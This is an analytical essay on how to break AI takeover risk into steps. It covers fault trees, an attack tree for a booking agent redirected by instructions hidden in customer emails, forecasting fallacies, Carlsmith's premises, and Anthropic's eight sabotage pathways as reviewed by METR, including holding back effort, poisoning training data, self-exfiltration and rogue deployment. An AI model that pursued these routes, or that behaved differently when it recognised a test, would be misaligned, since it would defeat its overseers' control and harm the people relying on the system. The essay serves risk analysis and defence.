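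The top event is a major global catastrophe. It requires two things. An ASI must gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these main branches has three conditions, and all six must hold:

- For the advantage: superintelligence from takeoff is possible, people create a seed AI, and containment fails.
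- For the unsafe actions: human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

The six conditions show where experts disagree. Some authors doubt that humans could ever build a seed AI. Others expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative on its own, which would make the fifth condition fail. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro disagreed, arguing that even the goal of playing chess well could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources. Bostrom thinks an ASI with a decisive advantage would be impossible to deter.

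Some of the conditions branch further. A seed AI may have a novel design or be an emulation of a whole human brain, which requires people to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run it. Attempts to make the AI's goals safe may rely on mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff or some other approach. Each of the three approaches can fail in five ways, such as a flawed theory or a coding error, and each failure can occur before or during takeoff. That makes 30 basic events for one of the six conditions.

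In some places, Barrett and Baum were unsure which gate to use. For example, they considered four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, and marked the gate joining them "AND/OR?". With an AND gate, safety fails only if all four measures fail, whereas with an OR gate it fails if any one of them does. If each measure independently failed half the time, the probability of failure would be about 6 per cent with the AND gate and about 94 per cent with the OR gate. Better estimates for the individual measures would not show which gate is right. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate.

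Even a gate that is clearly AND or OR is easy to get wrong. The paper states that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but the next sentence restates this as takeoff happening *and* nobody containing the result. The AND version fits the rest of the model, since a superintelligence that stays contained has gained no decisive advantage.

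ASI-PATH treats each event as true or false rather than assigning it a probability, because many of the values were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. Barrett and Baum still considered the diagram useful for seeing which uncertainties matter and where people could intervene. They linked particular events to five interventions, including review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI itself.

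The model is less useful for judging whether a particular system could take over. Its top event is catastrophe, and the paper assumes for the sake of analysis that losing control of humanity's future is not in itself catastrophic, so takeover is somewhere inside the left-hand branch. The tree treats an ASI's escape from containment as a basic event and therefore omits the persuasion or hacking that an escape might require. The model also does not cover gradual scenarios.

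### MATRA, an attack tree for a present-day agent

A tree can be more concrete when the system already exists. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. In their case study, a lone developer runs an online booking service and lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the main database.

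The method has four stages. The analyst first maps the system, including where data flows and which parts accept input from outsiders. Next, the owner rates how bad it would be if somebody stole, altered or blocked each asset. For the booking service, the owner rated eight of the nine harmful outcomes high. The third stage is to draw an attack tree with one of these outcomes as its root. Below the root are objectives that must all succeed, then techniques for each objective, and finally the specific openings in the system.

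In the fourth stage, the analyst rates the likelihood of each opening as low, moderate or high. An objective gets the rating of its most likely opening, since an attacker will look for the easiest way in. The outcome gets the rating of its least likely objective, since the attacker must achieve all of them. The analyst combines the outcome's rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

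One tree concerns a malicious customer who wants other customers' personal data. The customer must both redirect the agent, by hiding instructions in a support email, and get the data out. Both objectives rate high, and the risk score is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the network, leaves the score at 9 because the agent can still send data out by message. Restricting whom the agent may write to and cleaning its outgoing messages lower the score to 3. Redirecting the agent is still just as easy, because it has to read customers' emails.

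Another tree has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent mistakenly cancels the paid ones too. The risk is 6, and falls to 3 if the agent has read-only access to the database. In both trees, the effective remedy restricts the agent's affordances without changing its skill.

The scoring rule does not assume that steps are independent, but taking the lowest value at an AND gate amounts to assuming that they succeed or fail together. Applied to the probabilities in the invented example, the rule would therefore give 0.5, well above both 0.20 and 0.30. At an OR gate, it can instead underestimate the risk, and Van hamme and colleagues warn that this may happen when several moderately likely paths interact. The ratings also depend on expert judgement, and the analyst may miss an attack.

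MATRA is close to a takeover analysis, but its case study does not include a misaligned agent. The four sources of threat are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident, so the agent causes harm only through misuse or by mistake. An analyst could add a misaligned agent as a fifth source, but would then have to assume that the attacker starts inside the system, with working passwords.

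### Opponents, parallel steps and missing records

Fixed probabilities are unreliable when an opponent can choose which path to attack. In the invented example, c has a probability of 0.2. If a defender blocks a, a capable system may put all its effort into c and raise that probability. The system may also try more than once. If it makes five independent attempts at c, each with a 0.2 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.67. The figure could be lower in practice, because real attempts are rarely independent and a failed one may alert the defenders. Jackson and colleagues object that most risk models show one likely path against one assumed defence at a single moment, while in practice both sides adapt, sometimes within a single attack.

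The order of steps is a problem mainly for kill chains. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, judges the kill chain the least transferable of three security frameworks, because an autonomous AI may not act in a set sequence. Many copies of an agent could seek money, computing power and human helpers at the same time. Stopping one effort would not necessarily stop the others, and detecting the agents at a late stage would not prove that they had completed the earlier ones.

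An ordinary AND gate can handle parallel steps because it ignores order, but trees represent loops poorly. For example, an AI could spend money on computing power, run more copies of itself, and use them to earn more money. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell engineers to cut such loops so that no event is its own cause. Cutting the loop loses little when the problem is a broken signal between two machines, but in a takeover scenario the loop may be the main source of growth. Trees can also miss losses that involve no failed part. Analysts of whole systems look for these losses, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example of a shutdown command that arrives too late.

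Gradual takeovers fit fault trees worst, because a fault tree needs a top event that either happens or doesn't, and Christiano's story has no such event. An analyst could choose a threshold, such as the point at which no government can switch the systems off, but would have to defend that choice before building the tree.

The probabilities are the weakest part of a fault tree for AI takeover. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) notes that the calculated result relies heavily on the failure models of the basic events, which come from outside the tree. Engineers can count how often valves stick, but no one has a record of AI takeovers, and analysts have only fragments of evidence for the individual steps.

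Multiplying stage probabilities can give badly wrong results even in cybersecurity, where evidence is much better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated the chance that an AI-assisted attack takes over an organisation's network. Multiplying the estimates for the separate stages gave 0.084. Evidence from tests of a complete attack, at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gave 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper uses the higher figure and doesn't explain the gap. Progress in AI may account for some of it, since the stage estimates came from a 2025 study. The product may also be too low because experts rated each stage for an average attacker.

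### What the 2026 workshop proposed

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, mostly to identify open questions about modelling AI misuse and some forms of loss of control. They start from the premise that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. They found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk.

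Bayesian networks are one remedy for false independence. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes, so an analyst could make both a and b depend on persuasive skill. But the tables grow quickly. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight entries, and one with ten needs 1,024. Because of the work involved, Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical case for models with few quantities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops.

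To account for opponents who adapt, analysts could add time and the defenders' responses to the diagram, or simulate many attackers and defenders that react to each other. Both options require more estimates. Analysts could instead keep the diagram simple and revise it often. Participants generally wanted analysts to revise it when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable model, and to record the assumptions behind each number so that they can see which no longer hold. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

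Analysts cannot fully make up for the lack of outcomes to check their models against. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can still test parts of a model. In some trials, researchers measure how much better novice hackers do with access to an AI system, which checks one estimate in a larger tree. Analysts can also vary each input to see whether the result depends on it. If the result stays stable, errors in the inputs have little effect on it, but the model may still be wrong.

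Experts have to fill the remaining gaps, but few people know both AI and the relevant field. Some research groups have tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but note that it is circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A model that recognises the purpose of the questions could bias its answers, which is a particular problem in a study of misaligned AI.

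Workshop participants came closest to agreeing that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk and still rank the interventions in the same order. This happens in the invented example, where blocking s ranks first, a second and c third whether or not a and b are independent. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and no takeover model has a record of predictions to judge it by.

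## How finely to divide a scenario

The grain of a decomposition is the size of its steps. In the invented five-step route, an analyst could keep "the copies obtain money and computing power" as one step, or split it into earning money, opening an account with a cloud provider, passing the identity check and renting the machines. Both versions describe the same events, so a consistent analyst would give them the same probability. Real analysts are rarely that consistent, so the number of steps can change their conclusion about the whole scenario.

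The more steps an analyst divides a scenario into, the higher the average probability of each step must be to keep the total the same. Suppose an analyst divides a scenario into five steps and gives each a 0.7 chance of success, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The scenario then has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A colleague splits each step in two, thinks 0.7 is still about right for each of the ten, and gets 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, which is a sixth of the first estimate for the same scenario. To be consistent with the first estimate, the colleague must give the two halves of each step probabilities that multiply to 0.7. Each half must then average about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), given the half before it. Twenty steps would need an average of about 0.91.

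### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after reading a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or at most 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent.

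Trump's success doesn't prove that 2 per cent was a bad estimate in 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The 25 per cent is harder to defend, because a candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably much stronger than Silver had assumed and should have better odds at the fifth.

Failing to condition on earlier steps is the most important of the fallacy's three mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks that even forecasters who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Forecasters could easily adjust too little for the five-step route as well, where an agent that has got through the early steps probably either is unusually capable or faces unusually careless defenders.

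People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. The markets' figure for Trump required about 90 per cent for one of the remaining stages and 80 per cent for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. If forecasters won't give probabilities that high, anyone can push their estimate towards zero by adding stages, which will tempt motivated sceptics to add more.

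The remaining mistake is to treat optional steps as necessary by ignoring other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from Silver's list. The sixth stage was an "endgame" at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing a body in the hope of reviving the person later, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route with a serious chance of working. He conceded that it is very hard to properly imagine the earlier steps succeeding. An early version of his model also had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone were given a 75 per cent chance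 of causing failure.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because it makes people think through the steps, which protects them from over-optimistic plans. He notes that businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass from one stage to the next, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. But businesses can measure these rates by counting the people who pass each stage, and takeover analysts have no such counts.

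There is little direct evidence on whether dividing a question makes forecasts more accurate. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024), found surprisingly few studies that compared divided forecasts with undivided ones. Several of these studies found that dividing improved accuracy, but they dealt with trends in data over time, not chains of events. According to the review, dividing a question can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to judge than the whole, or if forecasters get tired.

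niplav then had GPT-4 answer 100 forecasting questions in two ways. On a scale where zero is perfect, the model scored −0.439 when it gave a probability directly and −0.206 when it multiplied conditional steps. This surprised niplav, who had expected the direct forecasts to win. However, the direct prompt allowed only a bare number, while the other prompt made the model write out its reasoning. niplav's best guess is that multiplying does push estimates towards zero, but that the extra thought more than makes up for it.

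### Long stories and long lists

Leaving a scenario whole is also risky, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Each added detail can only lower a story's probability, because one more thing must be true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky originally called the fallacy he identified the "conjunction fallacy fallacy", because he thought people were overcorrecting for the conjunction fallacy.

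Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the conjunction fallacy on forecasts. In 1982, they asked half of a group of 245 students to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked the other half about a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake, even though the first includes the second.

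Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 per cent. Another group gave 0.47 per cent to a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and that the answer raises their estimate for the two together. A vivid takeover story in which each event leads naturally to the next can easily lead readers to this error. Assigning a probability to each step gives some protection, though the probabilities are still intuitive guesses.

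Detail can also raise an estimate when it lists alternatives instead of adding requirements. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation for why different descriptions of the same event lead to different judgements. Its central claim, the unpacking principle, is that an event generally seems more likely when its description lists specific possibilities. For example, people judge death from "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" more likely than death from "an accident".

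Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. All read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and were told that she had only one condition. Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

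On the short list, "none of the above" got an average of 50 per cent. The long list named some of the possibilities this option had covered, and the average total for all of them was 69 per cent. For the same patient, gastroenteritis averaged 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

In another of their experiments, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living more than ten years and together covered every possibility. The average estimates added up to 164 per cent. The doctors gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to those not mentioned.

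In a fault tree, dividing an AND gate more finely tends to lower the estimate, while dividing an OR gate more finely tends to raise it. An analyst who lists eight things that must go right for an AI to get money will probably reach a lower figure than one who lists eight ways to get it. Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an event less likely when the alternatives to it are broken into specific cases, so a long list of ways to stop the AI should make takeover seem less likely. An analyst can therefore influence the estimate by choosing where to add detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which for takeover means describing the defenders' options as finely as the AI's.

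### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known test case is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked whether, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. His argument concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

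The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasting exercise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
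|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
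| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not change the six original figures.

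Only the first five premises concern takeover, because the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be. Multiplying those five gives about 5.4 per cent for Carlsmith and 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters. Dividing the scenario into premises shows where this tenfold difference comes from, which a single overall figure would have hidden. The superforecasters agreed with Carlsmith that people may well build dangerous systems, and gave the first three premises together 42 per cent, twice his 21. But they thought such systems very unlikely to do enormous damage and then disempower everyone, and gave the fourth and fifth premises together only about 1 per cent, against his 26.

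Much of the argument about the report has been about how it divides the scenario, starting with *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was far too low and blamed part of the gap on the multiple-stage fallacy. If people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give every step a probability of about one half, n steps produce 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the topic. Six steps give about 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

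Carlsmith anticipated the complaint in an appendix to his report, which condenses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These again multiply to about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises.

Soares made quick estimates with both versions and got 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six. He took the drop as a sign that he too had fallen for the fallacy to some extent. The drop is small compared with the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps.

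The superforecasters' figures changed more. Asked for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave 1 per cent, five times the 0.2 per cent obtained by multiplying their separate answers. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. Nor is it clear which figure is better, because the multiple-stage fallacy could make 0.2 per cent too low and the conjunction fallacy could make 1 per cent too high.

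Soares also objected that Carlsmith makes catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on a long chain of conditions, so humanity is safe if any one of the six fails. Soares invented a counterpart in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, humanity has only a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if one of the three conditions failed, for instance if the problem turned out to be easy enough for a mediocre research community. That is fair, but critics also fault Carlsmith's own list for treating optional conditions as necessary. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false and calls his estimate a lower bound, though he doubts that the missing routes account for most of the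 risk.

The most useful disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about the line between premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith separates a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4) from the loss of all human power (premise 5) because he thinks people might react to the damage in time, with recalls, laws or international bans. Soares expects few systems to be capable of the first but not the second, and expects people to waste any warning they get. If he is right, premise 5 should have a probability close to 1 given premise 4. Carlsmith said he was considering a revision in that direction. Whether to separate the two premises therefore depends on whether anything is likely to stop the process between them.

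*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently, restating it as a set of closely related claims. For example, it treats situational awareness as a separate precondition.

### When to stop dividing

Carlsmith replied to Soares that the right number of steps depends on the argument. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack combines separate unlikely events, so a forecaster ought to multiply their probabilities. Where one underlying factor drives several steps, Carlsmith would make that factor its own step. In Silver's forecast, that factor might have been whether Trump was a really effective campaigner.

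This is sound advice but leaves much to personal judgment. A more practical rule is to divide a step only if the pieces are testable, roughly separable and needed for the decision.

A step is testable if people can agree in advance on what would count as success or failure. The trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise makes this easier, though he considers his premises too imprecise for a prediction market. Too much precision, however, excludes cases that ought to count. If the fourth premise required the systems to steal the trillion dollars from banks, it would leave out an attack on power grids. Dividing should stop when the pieces become harder to judge than the whole. A security manager may know roughly how often employees fall for fraudulent messages, but probably has no idea how often a third message persuades someone who ignored the first two.

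Two steps are separable if success at one leaves real doubt about the other. Filling in a cloud provider's form and passing its identity check are separable, because an agent that handles the form easily may still fail the check. Persuading an engineer and persuading a supplier are not separable if the same skill determines success at both. Conditional probabilities can in principle account for the correlation, but Silver's forecast shows how badly people estimate these probabilities, so it is safer to merge the two steps or ask about the shared skill directly.

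A scenario needs to be divided only as finely as the decision it informs requires. Managers who are considering whether to stop an agent from opening cloud accounts need account-opening as a separate step, but gain nothing from dividing it into choosing a provider, filling in the form and entering payment details. To estimate risk, the analyst can compare the results at two levels of detail. Suppose the estimated probability of the scenario is 17 per cent with five steps and 3 per cent with ten. If the managers would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent risk, they don't need to know which estimate is better, because both are too high. If their limit is 10 per cent, the analyst has to find out which steps cause the difference before anyone relies on either estimate.

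Testers often have good reason to divide a scenario more finely than someone estimating risk would. They might split renting a machine into a dozen small tasks to see exactly where a model gets stuck. But multiplying a dozen guessed success rates would reintroduce the multiple-stage fallacy, so for a risk estimate it is better to have the model attempt the whole rental and count how often it succeeds.

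## Whether a list of steps or routes can be complete

A decomposition at the right level of detail can still miss steps or whole routes. An analyst who has never rented a cloud computer might leave the identity check out of the invented five-step route. The analyst might also miss a whole route, such as one in which an employee lets the agent use the company's own servers.

Testers can find steps missing from a list by trying the route it describes. For example, an agent that tries to rent a machine will run into the identity check even if nobody listed it. Nobody can safely try a whole takeover, but testers can try many of its parts. Missing routes are harder to find, because trying one route doesn't reveal the others.

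The two kinds of gap weaken opposite arguments:

- Takeover is possible if *some* route exists on which *every* step can succeed.
- Takeover is impossible if *every* route has *some* step that cannot succeed.

Someone who argues that takeover is possible needs only one route but has to list all of its steps, since the argument fails if a forgotten step can't succeed. Arguing that takeover is impossible requires covering every route, but most steps can be left out because one blocked step closes a route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains the similar pattern in probabilities. A disaster that requires several conditions together is at most as likely as the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them. A sound estimate for one route is therefore a minimum for the overall probability of takeover,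 and ruling that route out does not provide a maximum.

An analyst can sometimes cover every route without listing them all by finding a step they share (in fault-tree terms, an event in every minimal cut set). Dividing the routes with a yes-or-no question also covers them all. For example, any takeover by a company's agent starts either on computers the company controls or somewhere else. "Somewhere else" doesn't tell a tester what to test, though. More specific entries are more useful, but a list of them is more likely to miss a route.

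### Missing branches in a fault tree

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three psychologists published in 1978 on whether people notice such gaps. They showed one group of college students a fault tree for a car that won't start, with six main branches and a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a car not starting came from each category. The instructions warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

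| Cause of delay | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
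| "Other" if students had allowed for the missing branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 per cent of delays to starting, ignition and mischief. Students who couldn't see those branches should have moved that 39 per cent to "other", making "other" six times as large. Instead, they less than doubled "other" and assigned most of the rest of the 39 per cent to the branches they could see. The comparison measures consistency between groups, not accuracy, because nobody counted real breakdowns and the full tree may also have left out some causes.

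Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same task. With three branches missing, they gave "other" 21.5 per cent when they should have given it 44.1 per cent. They moved about 41 per cent of the missing branches' share to "other", compared with about 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems harsh given that difference, though the groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

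A follow-up study, which matters more for takeover estimates, found that people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. An incomplete takeover tree could likewise lower its readers' overall estimate, even if it includes a box for other routes. The students at least knew about cars, whereas nobody has experience of takeovers to draw on.

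Slovic and colleagues also describe the kinds of pathway that experts tend to overlook. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems, because the damage accumulates. Levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose. A company could repeat the levee mistake by trusting its monitoring enough to give its AI agents more access.

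Engineers can sometimes compensate for an incomplete list of causes by counting failures. About 1 in 300 new dams fails during the first filling of its reservoir, and that figure includes failures from causes nobody listed. Analysts of AI takeover can't do the same because they have no such count.

### Sotala's alternative routes

Sotala objected to the habit of discussing AI risk through one story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics rightly complain that the story depends on many specific details. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* sets out alternatives for each part of the story, several of which could lead to disaster by themselves.

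Escape is only one way for an AI to gain autonomy. Its owners might release it for profit, for criminal purposes, on ethical grounds, because they think it is safe, or out of desperation, perhaps because they are close to death. The AI might also be in charge while still confined. If a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, employees may not want to risk their jobs by going against its advice.

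The timing can vary too. A misaligned AI might attempt a takeover with a slim chance of success if it feared that a rival AI would act first, though analysts often assume it would wait until it was almost sure to win. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many systems of modest ability act on this fear, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

His summary table has two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several. These combine in 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 ways, before counting differences in when the AI turns against people. Many of the combinations are implausible or fall short of takeover, but working through them can reveal routes that a storyteller would miss. This method still misses any route outside the table, which lists "something else" as one of the nine sources of capability.

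Routes can also combine. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage and pointed out that the routes are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

A long list of routes doesn't by itself mean that takeover is likely. If most of the 324 combinations require an AI with aims that conflict with people's, better alignment would make all of those less likely at once. The list is stronger evidence against relying on a single barrier, since even a perfect defence against escape wouldn't protect against an AI that its owners release.

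### Routes that nobody has foreseen

Analysts may have the most trouble listing the routes open to a system that plans better than they do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense to a novice playing against it. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by choosing the same moves.

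The novice can still be confident of losing. *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, describes how people become surer of the outcome as they become less sure of the next move. If takeover resembles chess, an analyst who can't name an AI's route could still reasonably expect it to succeed.

The analogy assumes that a winning route exists. A better planner will find more of the available routes, but there may not be any. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited intelligence would face limits in some domains, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain.

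The chess novice also knows that the program will only make legal moves. Developers can try to create the same certainty about an AI agent by restricting what it can access, which leaves fewer routes to list. That works only if the restrictions hold, and in 2026 agents broke out of test environments that their developers had thought secure.

Sceptics object that nobody can test a route that nobody has specified. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument to answer. They consider a book by Yudkowsky and Soares the nearest thing to one, but say it contains less evidence than its title leads readers to expect. The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the problem they raise is real. A failed takeover attempt in a test rules out only the route tried, so no number of failures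 can disprove the claim that an unlisted route exists.

One new route would refute the opposite claim, that the list is complete, but no number of tests could confirm it. Neither side can justify great confidence by pointing to routes that nobody has examined. Those who expect unlisted routes could make their claim more testable by predicting, for instance, that testers will keep finding unexpected ways past each new model's safeguards. Years without such discoveries would then count against that claim.

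### What published lists leave out

Several of the best-known analyses leave out gradual takeovers. Carlsmith's covers only systems that make and carry out plans, and Bengio and colleagues' covers only AI systems that actively undermine control. In gradual scenarios such as Sotala's, no AI needs to plan a takeover, so testing for planning ability would give no warning of one.

Lists can also omit indirect undermining, in which an AI weakens human control without seizing anything, for example by doing poor safety research. METR excluded it from its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic gave it much more room in a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which covers "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight pathways that Anthropic considered:

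1. holding back effort across safety research in general
2. sabotaging particular safety research
3. hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
6. running a lasting rogue deployment inside the company
7. sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers
8. sabotaging decisions in major governments

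Only pathways 5 and 6 resemble the classic story of an AI escaping. Each of the eight pathways ends at an intermediate outcome that would create the conditions for a later catastrophe. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to list everything that could follow, provided that every serious route passes through one of the eight. METR agreed that low risk on all eight indicates low sabotage risk overall, but gave no argument for this in its review. Even if the eight pathways cover sabotage, they don't cover people's growing reliance on AI systems that aren't sabotaging anything.

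METR found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning on pathways 1, 4 and 8, though it mostly agreed that they add little risk. Anthropic's argument for all three relied on its tests of the model's aims, which METR thought the model might recognise as tests. METR had also seen misbehaviour that those tests missed. Holding back effort and poisoning data are quiet forms of sabotage, so the argument is seriously weak if its main evidence against them is that the model seems well-intentioned.

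METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Like the count of dam failures, that record covers routes nobody listed, but only those that would have caused visible trouble within weeks. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although METR says the one passage it reworded at this stage didn't affect its main conclusions.

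A list can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. METR wanted Anthropic to state its assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If another developer started to, the case against pathway 7 would be much weaker.

### Starting from control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that starts from how people control a system, instead of from routes or broken parts. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

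1. Define the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
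4. Work out loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a correct action could fail to take effect.

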